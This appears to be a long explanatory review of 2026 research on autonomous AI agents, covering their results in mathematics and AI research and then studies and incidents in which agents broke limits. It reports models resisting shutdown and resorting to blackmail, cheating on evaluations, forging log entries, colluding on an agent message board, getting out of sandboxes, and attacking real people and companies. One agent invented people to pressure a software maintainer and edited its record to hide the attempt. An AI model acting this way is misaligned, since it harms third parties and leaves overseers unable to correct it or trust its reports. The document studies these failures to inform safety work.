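In AlphaProof Nexus, an older system from Google DeepMind, the developers set the search procedure in advance. The system kept a collection of partial proofs, had some copies of a model improve them and others rank them, and could pass individual steps to a specialized theorem prover. It solved 44 of the 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May 2026, solved 147 with the basic scaffold, at a similar cost per solution. Adamczewski suggests that developers may do better to give a model simple tools and let it choose how to use them. That would support autonomy in reasoning, but Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the main model in AlphaProof Nexus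 and may simply be better at mathematics.

The total of 147 may also include solutions to the wrong problem, because an AI had translated the conjectures into Lean and Adamczewski did not check the translations. One conjecture was that a sequence matches another sequence shown in a published figure. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was trivial.

### Research that no program can grade

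Most research questions have no automatic checker like Lean, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had the people who knew each question best grade the work. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and whether developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it learned from. The agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, and rented processors for experiments. Each original paper's writers then reviewed the agent's work on the same question as they would a conference submission.

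They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and run hundreds of experiments, needing human help only with matters such as a bug in the scaffold, so engineering was not the problem. Of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

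The agents' judgment was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could work. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt must fail.

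The agents also made poor use of good advice. Kirgis and colleagues had given them AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

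Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether a scientist who read those reviews for an hour a day could have rescued the papers, perhaps by telling the agent to go back to its earlier ideas. If so, that would be evidence that partial autonomy works better than full autonomy. The study also had no human team working under the same six-day limit. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing time, so the rejections show that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but they don't show that people would have done better in six days.

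Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the design. They published their logs and reviews so that others can check their work. They also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, but the result was much the same. It found better data but again ran experiments too small to be conclusive.

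### Agents, human ideas, and both

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, come closer to comparing people, AI and the two together. Working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, they had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. All five could read one another's results.

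The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and a method raises that to 90%, the method scores three quarters. The agents improved scores on all ten behaviors. The leading methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further testing worked on larger models.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten behaviors, and had up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

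Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the agents could revise their methods after seeing results and the human researchers could not. This matters because a method's combined score for a behavior is zero unless the method improves results on every test for that behavior. On three of the seven behaviors, no human proposal that left the model's other abilities intact scored above zero. Researchers would normally change a method that scored zero and try again.

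The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 would look about eight points better than it was. The best of four, roughly the number of human proposals per behavior, would look about three points better. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. Still, luck of this size could explain only a small part of the gap on deception.

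Another part of the study is more useful for judging autonomy. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, with the same model and seven behaviors. The two groups did about equally well.

This comparison covers only one of many decisions. Agents in both groups had read the same human research before starting, and those given a proposal could abandon it after trying it properly. No researcher looked at the results halfway through and suggested something else, which is the kind of help the agents in the NeurIPS test seemed to need. People had also done much of the work beforehand by choosing the behaviors and deciding which tests to score. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for dividing the work, with people building the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining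 what the agents find.

Agents also beat human researchers in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a related study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and here too a program could score each attempt.

### Tests in biology and chemistry

Outside mathematics and AI research, AI systems also do better at well-defined work than at open exploration. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Addressing Scientific Challenges Across Scales* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 systems on about 200 tasks from drug discovery, genetics, health records and two kinds of cell biology. The systems did well when a task had a fixed procedure and clear criteria. They did worse at improving molecules to meet several requirements at once, and they struggled to explore on their own or produce new insights. Some also carried out tasks without checking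 whether the tasks made sense.

Agents made mistakes even in routine chemistry. Chemists often store a drug as a salt, and a salt made with hydrochloric acid weighs about 36 atomic mass units more per molecule than the drug alone. Many agents calculated the weight of the whole salt when the task called for the drug. The best system at this kind of work used a chemistry program that removes the extra parts first. A narrow tool corrected a general agent's mistake, much as the developer of chemistry simulations in an earlier section expected.

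Liu and colleagues used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with stronger ones. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of what agents can do now. The systems also differed in both model and scaffold, so the ranking doesn't separate the effects of the two.

*SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find out what is already known, a step that comes before any experiment. The hardest tasks required an agent to read many papers and build a table comparing their findings, and even the best systems scored below 20%. The examiners compared each table with an answer the agent didn't have, so the agent got no signal while working that it had missed a paper. An answer that is easy for an examiner to check may still give an agent no feedback to guide its search.

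### How agents narrow the search

Agents that share a model may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed against flattery had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, following one influential approach. Of the methods proposed against power-seeking, 95% taught the model to prefer one answer over another. Liu and colleagues also saw different agents converge on the same methods.

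This weakens the case for running many agents. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of trying the approach that works. The chance that at least one tries it is about 65% if they choose independently, but only 10% if they all make the same choice. In that case, running the other nine adds cost without improving the odds.

The narrowing may do little harm when the popular approach is good. In Chen and colleagues' runs, agents that explored more widely did not score higher, and for two behaviors the agents switched to another approach once it did better. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered new, the resulting method against power-seeking did much better than the usual one in simulated conversations, but the one against flattery did worse.

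People might not have explored more widely than the agents. The same judge gave the human proposals novelty scores of 36 and 41 out of 100 for the two behaviors, slightly below the 39 and 42 it gave the agents' ordinary winning methods. An AI may judge novelty poorly, but these scores give no reason to think that adding people would automatically broaden the search. Agents also don't always repeat themselves. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six solutions to one Erdős problem, and three among its four solutions to another.

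The narrowing in the NeurIPS test was different because each agent began with several ideas and discarded the ambitious ones too early. Running more agents could help if some of them kept pursuing those ideas, but it would do little for agents that all start with the same idea.

### What checking costs

Three of these studies used Opus 4.8. It solved 30% of the sequence conjectures, found better training methods than those humans proposed, and wrote two papers that experts rejected. General ability can't explain these different results, because the model was the same each time. The subject can't fully explain them either, since the training methods and the rejected papers were both AI research.

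The difference that best fits the results is whether the agent could cheaply find out that it was wrong. Suppose an agent spends $50 on each attempt and one attempt in 100 succeeds. If a program checks the answers for almost nothing, a success costs about $5,000. If an expert must spend eight hours checking each answer at $150 an hour, a success costs about $125,000. When checking is cheap, an autonomous search can afford 99 failures, so poor judgment about where to look does much less damage.

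Three studies can't prove this, because they also differed in length, budget and what counted as success. Producing a conference paper is harder than improving a score on a fixed test. Better AI reviewers might reduce the difference by making open-ended research easier to check. The reviewers in the NeurIPS test rejected both papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognized a good one.

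Being able to check an answer easily also doesn't show that the question was worth asking. FrontierMath Erdős measures the ability to solve problems that Erdős and Bloom had already judged interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. This is Battleday and Gershman's hard problem in a field where checking an answer can take almost no effort.

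The chemist's project involves both kinds of work. An agent could use a quick test on cells to try thousands of compounds and learn from each one, much as the agents did with their training methods, but judging how well the test predicts a compound's effect in a patient's lungs would be slow and expensive.

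## Experiments on how autonomous systems treat limits

The chemist might tell her agent to use only one approved laboratory. If that laboratory couldn't run a test the project needed, the agent could report the problem and stop, or it could open an account at another laboratory in her name. Since 2025, researchers have put many AI systems in situations like this, where breaking a limit is one way to finish the task.

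An agent that opened the account might only be overreaching, or breaking a limit to do the work the chemist gave it. Or it might have a goal of its own, such as staying switched on, and be using the drug project to pursue it. To find out, the chemist could cancel the project. An overreaching agent would have no further use for the account, but an agent with another goal might try to keep it. The experiments rarely include this kind of test, so their results often fit both explanations.

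### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Lynch and colleagues had language models work in simulated companies. Giving a model a goal that conflicted with the company's, or threatening to replace it, made harmful behavior more common. According to parts of Anthropic's account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the study showed at least some willingness to commit blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, but knew of no such case in real use.

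Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran a simpler test the same year. They had models work through a series of questions and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next question would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer more questions anyway. Some leading models resisted, and the researchers concluded that resistance to shutdown may be hard to eliminate in some systems.

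A model that resisted shutdown might have been trying to stay on or to finish the questions. The researchers could tell which by shutting models down after the last question, when resisting would no longer help with the task.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers how far such a result supports predictions of catastrophe. The weakest claim is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. A stronger claim is that some future systems will do so too, and the strongest is that they will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model answering a few extra questions is evidence for the first claim but very little evidence for the last. Most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

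A more general criticism is that researchers contrive these scenarios. Summerfield and colleagues argued in 2025 that such research was anecdotal and lacked proper control conditions. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, accept much of this. The first versions of their own scenarios typically produced no bad behavior, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They note that Lynch and colleagues had made similar adjustments.

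Adjusting a scenario this way can make it look as if there is an effect when there isn't one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. Researchers write 20 scenarios that include a threat and run each one 20 times. About four times in five, at least one scenario will show misbehavior in 15% or more of its runs by chance. If the researchers pick that scenario, remove the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall toward 5%, and they may conclude that the threat had tripled the rate.

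The criticism applies to the rates and some of the explanations, but not to the finding that models can behave this way. Anthropic (2026) was still studying agentic misalignment that summer, in simulations with newer models from six developers, although it was again actively looking for bad behavior. It also cited a case outside the laboratory, in which an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

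### Changing one condition at a time

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out which features of a scenario cause the behavior. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, though much of it is mild compared with blackmail. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can bury a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI.

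They then independently varied 12 features of each scenario, such as whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's goals, whether the model was under threat, and the scenario's date. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models released by about the end of 2025. When they adjusted scenarios to produce bad behavior, they tested the changes on random combinations of features and random models, which reduces the risk of picking lucky results.

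Their statistical model treats each feature as multiplying the odds of bad behavior:

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting odds for a particular model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. If the starting rate is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. A feature that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 99, or about 2%. Three such features make them 8 to 99, or about 7.5%. So several mild pressures can together raise the rate considerably even if each has little effect alone.

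Instructions to act independently or to consult people had one of the four largest effects, in both weak and strong models. This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring the effect of autonomy. But it doesn't measure that effect directly, because only the instructions changed. The model had the same powers in both cases, and no person was there to approve or refuse anything. The model may also interpret an instruction to act independently as permission.

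The other large effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's, and telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict clearly affected a model in a given scenario, it increased the bad behavior. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects, and telling a model that people would review its actions had even less consistent effects.

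These results fit Christiano's picture of wants that change with the prompt better than Soares's picture of a fixed goal, since much of the behavior depended on what people had written. Whether the bad action would actually achieve anything also made little difference, though it should matter a great deal to a system pursuing an outcome strategically. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as only some evidence against strategic behavior, because the models may have missed the relevant details, which were often subtler than the paragraphs describing a threat or a conflict.

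More capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. The effect was especially large for recent Claude models in a scenario where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer processors. The models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and the study counted this as unsanctioned because they hadn't done what the user asked. But stopping to ask is hardly a sign of too much autonomy, and a chemist might want an agent to do the same before spending her money.

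### Breaking the rules of ordinary tests

Researchers have also found models breaking limits in tests that were not designed to tempt them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines tests of computer security skills. The institute hides a piece of text in a simulated network and asks a model to break in and find it. The rules allow the model to attack some systems but not others. A second AI then checks the record of each run for violations.

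Every model in the analysis sometimes cheated or tried to, although no one had told it to. Common examples were looking up the answer online and attacking a system that was not the target. The second AI probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, and the institute suspects that differences in training matter more than capability.

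That is weak support for Soares's view that better agents should also be more determined to get around obstacles. But a stronger model may do more damage each time it cheats, even if it cheats no more often. These tasks also all ask a model to break into things, so it may be less careful about limits than it would be when searching for a drug.

Asking the models what they had done did not reliably reveal cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without any visible reasoning about whether it was allowed. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

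### The 122 runs

Later that month, the institute discovered that agents in another test had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The institute had given the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and had turned off the classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking.

The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organizations, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to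 make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by a single agent. The other models had no cases in 44 runs, but that would happen about 28% of the time even if they misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. They almost certainly misbehaved less often than Mythos 5, though this may be because they were less able to misbehave rather than more careful.

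Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. These conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why an agent used a connection meant for downloading tools to deceive someone.

Unclear instructions may partly explain the agents' behavior. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet or tell them not to trick people. The institute had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models with safety training. That seems reasonable, since managers don't normally have to tell new employees not to deceive people.

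In several runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. The institute thinks this encouraged the behavior but doesn't fully explain it, because agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The test lacks a comparison for judging autonomy because no group of runs had a person approving each outside message, a shorter task, or tools that could reach only the simulated network. Any of these might have prevented the attack. The maintainer, who was not part of the experiment, was the closest thing to a human approver and did stop the malicious code. This is one case in favor of human approval, although the institute says some attempts came close to succeeding and only human vigilance stopped them.

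### Telling the agent that the target is real

The agent's reasoning shows that it was unsure where it was. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as concluding that "GitHub is genuinely real", meaning the website where programmers share code. Yet the agent treated the programmers on the site as part of the exercise. If it believed they were fictional, the attack would be a dangerous mistake but not evidence of indifference to harm.

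The institute tested this in a follow-up study published in October. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and let it continue. In some versions, they added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked whether attacking would be harmful, the model often said it would but attacked anyway.

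The model also sometimes reasoned incorrectly that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. A merely confused model should make both kinds of mistake. The institute calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion lets the model continue its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names the same problem as one of two alignment failures behind this incident and breaches of real organizations in the company's own tests.

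In a separate analysis, Anthropic restarted the original run many times from the same point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Because the replays began from a moment that had already led to an attack once, the 83% figure is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack somebody during an ordinary task. The comparison between models is more informative. All four faced the same situation with the same freedom to act, so autonomy alone can't explain the difference.

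Choosing that moment somewhat favors the other models. Anthropic picked it because Mythos 5 had attacked then, and the other models might have weak points elsewhere. The other models were also continuing a history that Mythos 5 had written, and they might have acted differently after a history of their own.

### Asking permission when nobody answers

AISI published another test on September 28, this time entirely in simulation. It measured how often OpenAI's models attacked software outside the limits of a security task, again with the classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

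The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may exaggerate the difference in how often the models attempt attacks, because these rates count only completed ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol began an attack in 30% of runs but finished only a fifth of those, it would score 6%, while a model that began attacks equally often and nearly always finished them would score close to 30%. The institute did find, however, that Astra took part in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the earlier models.

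The institute also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in bounds. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets that were not on the list, so clearer limits are not enough by themselves.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither earlier model did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably had not written the reply.

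This resembles the chemist who approves every suggestion without reading it. Astra could ask, but asking didn't put a person in charge. It would be useful to know how often Astra attacks after a clear "no" and how often it waits when nobody answers. Comparing those rates with 29.2% would show how much real human approval helps. Companies could run this experiment without changing the model, since Astra already asks.

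OpenAI's own tests had ranked its models in the opposite order. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, because a model may have learned to respect limits in some situations but not others. But anyone who had read only one of the tests would have been confident of the wrong general conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

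### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it infers it might be in a test. AISI considers this a key problem for all alignment tests. This change in behavior can push results in either direction, depending on what the model infers the test is for.

A model that thinks researchers are checking its honesty may behave better than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. The test could also make a model look too dangerous, because a model that thinks its targets are fictional may see no harm in attacking them. The average rate of broken limits isn't enough to predict how a model will behave in real use. For example, a model that suspects a test in half of its runs and breaks a limit in 11% of all runs might break it in 2% of the runs where it is suspicious and 20% of the others, or the reverse. If it never suspected a test in real use, its rate there would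 be 20% in the first case and 2% in the second.

Sorting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test would only partly help, because the features that make a situation tempting also make it look artificial. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, conflicts between goals made the Claude 4.5 models more likely both to mention that they were in a test and to behave in unsanctioned ways. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with the rest would therefore mix up the effects of suspicion and conflict. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

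Researchers can make the tests more realistic instead. The institute has built one in which the model appears to be working as a programming agent inside an AI company. But realism has a drawback when the test involves hacking, since the 122 runs were realistic partly because they involved real people.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. An agent that is used to tests may treat a real situation as another test. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes Anthropic's own tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but breached real organizations because of a faulty setup. If an agent believed that nothing was real, a measured rate would be less reliable as a prediction, but the agent could still harm anyone it could reach.

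### Finishing the task or pursuing another goal

Most of the 2026 evidence points to overreach. The institute concluded that the Mythos 5 agent acted as it did, including using fake identities, to solve the task it had been set. The agents in that test didn't try to break out of their isolated computers or attack the institute's systems. An agent that secretly wanted to copy itself or gain power might have tried, although it might also have waited for a better chance.

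The 2025 experiments are more ambiguous because they threatened the models themselves. A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement may value its own survival, or it may be protecting the goal its prompt gave it. The second possibility is the instrumental pattern that Turner's theorem describes, in which staying on is useful for many different goals. A separate wish to survive would be less likely if the model stopped resisting once its task was finished, or once somebody told it that another model would finish the work.

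A third possibility, between overreach and an independent goal, is that a model has learned to pursue a high score, as Christiano suspected might happen to systems that earn reward in many situations. In most tests this looks the same as pursuing the task itself, because finding the hidden text achieves both. An impossible task can distinguish them, because someone who assigned it in good faith would want to hear that it couldn't be done, but reporting failure wouldn't earn the score.

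One of the tests in the institute's study of cheating was accidentally impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. A desire for a high score would explain this better than a desire to help the people running the test. It could also be a habit of persistence that training had rewarded, with no particular desire behind it. Researchers could test this by deliberately giving agents impossible tasks and varying whether an honest report of failure earns full marks. If agents still broke the rules when honesty would earn full marks, a habit of persistence would be a better explanation than a desire for the score.

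## Incidents with autonomous systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally gave impossible tasks to a large number of agents. Many of them spent days looking for ways to get a passing score anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the most serious of several incidents that year in which agents accessed systems their developers had not meant them to.

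### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

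Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety group. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Words such as "believed" and "wanted" below refer to that written reasoning.

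OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On July 8, one that had asked for help with an impossible task started a message board inside a shared service that supplied the agents with software. More than 50 agents were using the board within hours, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent the following days trying to get around the check they believed existed.

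Hundreds of agents divided up the work. While it was active, one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Some agents tried to swap the program they had to break into for an easier one, while others tried to alter their own records or learn how the scorer worked. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks.

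On July 10 an agent found login details for Hugging Face that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next day the agents broke into the company's systems, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part.

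OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They had administrator access to several parts of the network less than 13 hours after running their first command. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never took effect. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

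Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. On July 19 an alert about different activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these, they learned that it had already canceled some while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

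### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the solutions to their tasks. One of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's report also describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues disagree about the main motive. The agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, though some also looked for solutions. This account is probably the most reliable on motive, because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning and messages.

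The agents acted to make it look as if they had done the work, not just to get the answers. Any task with a grader could create the same incentive, so OpenAI could not have removed it just by storing the answers more securely. The behavior also fits the suspicion that training teaches some models to pursue a high score instead of the task itself.

Agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, which a wish for a high score doesn't explain. Some of them gave up very little. A recruiter told one agent that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen its flag and expected the scorer to fail it. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". OpenAI thinks this inclination developed from training in which agents did better by working together through an approved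 channel.

At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contain false entries, which show an agent running one command when it actually ran another. All the false entries that the investigators found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of the investigation, says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, although a person reading the records would have seen the same false entries.

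The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only the week of the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had produced about 5% of the activity. They could not question the unreleased research model that produced most of it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so the evidence on that comes mainly from the company.

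### Impossible tasks, persistence and missed warnings

OpenAI blames the attack on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In its own testing, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The research model also rarely gave up, because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. Agents were generally more likely to use the board the more reasoning they were allowed to do. Persistence and the faulty tasks made each other worse, so it is hard to say how much each was to blame. An impossible task does no harm if the agent reports that it is stuck, and a persistent agent usually has a legitimate way to finish a task that can be solved.

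Test designers can remove impossible tasks once they find them, but scientists can't. Nobody can tell the chemist in advance whether any compound will treat the lung disease she is studying, so she needs the persistence that worried Soares and that OpenAI calls crucial for complex tasks. Persistence in looking for a drug need not include persistence in getting around the people who set the limits, although the July agents had learned both kinds.

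OpenAI found signs of how they learned this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for that, so the agent took control of the computer and changed the time. It was rewarded too. OpenAI also reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

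That makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the attack as an "outlier scenario". The company's records show that agents left one another messages during training from May onward, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On June 27 a monitoring program raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run. The staff on call connected the alarm to a message board but advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on July 7, and the agents opened the new board a day later.

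Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alarm is particularly relevant to proposals for human review because people looked at what the agents were doing and had the power to stop it, but did not realize how serious it was. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance until later.

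After the attack, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and scaffold of its commercial products and measured how often the model broke into systems outside its task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tested a second AI that reviews risky actions, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records used for the test. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, but they suggest that the July agents were much more dangerous than the same models would be in normal use.

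A hundredfold reduction might not be enough when there are very many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would break into something, the reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to 10. Ten agents would probably find it much harder to organize an attack, especially with another AI checking their actions, but it took only one agent to start the message board.

### Other incidents that year

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during faulty tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation, so the faulty setup explains much more of their behavior than it does in the Hugging Face attack, where agents knew they had left their sandboxes. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

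On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, one of its agents got around the limits on its internet access during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California's attorney general alleges that the company detected the behavior within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until people stepped in. If that is right, the monitoring had improved since July but still could not stop an agent by itself.

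| Incident | Task | Limit exceeded | Known harm | How it came to light | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | Office work and a search for a data file | Agents messaged one another and reached the internet | None reported | An OpenAI team noticed some of it | About three months |
| Hugging Face, July | Break into practice programs | Agents worked together and attacked a real company | Stolen credentials, code and some private data | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI later found the cause | Three days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI |
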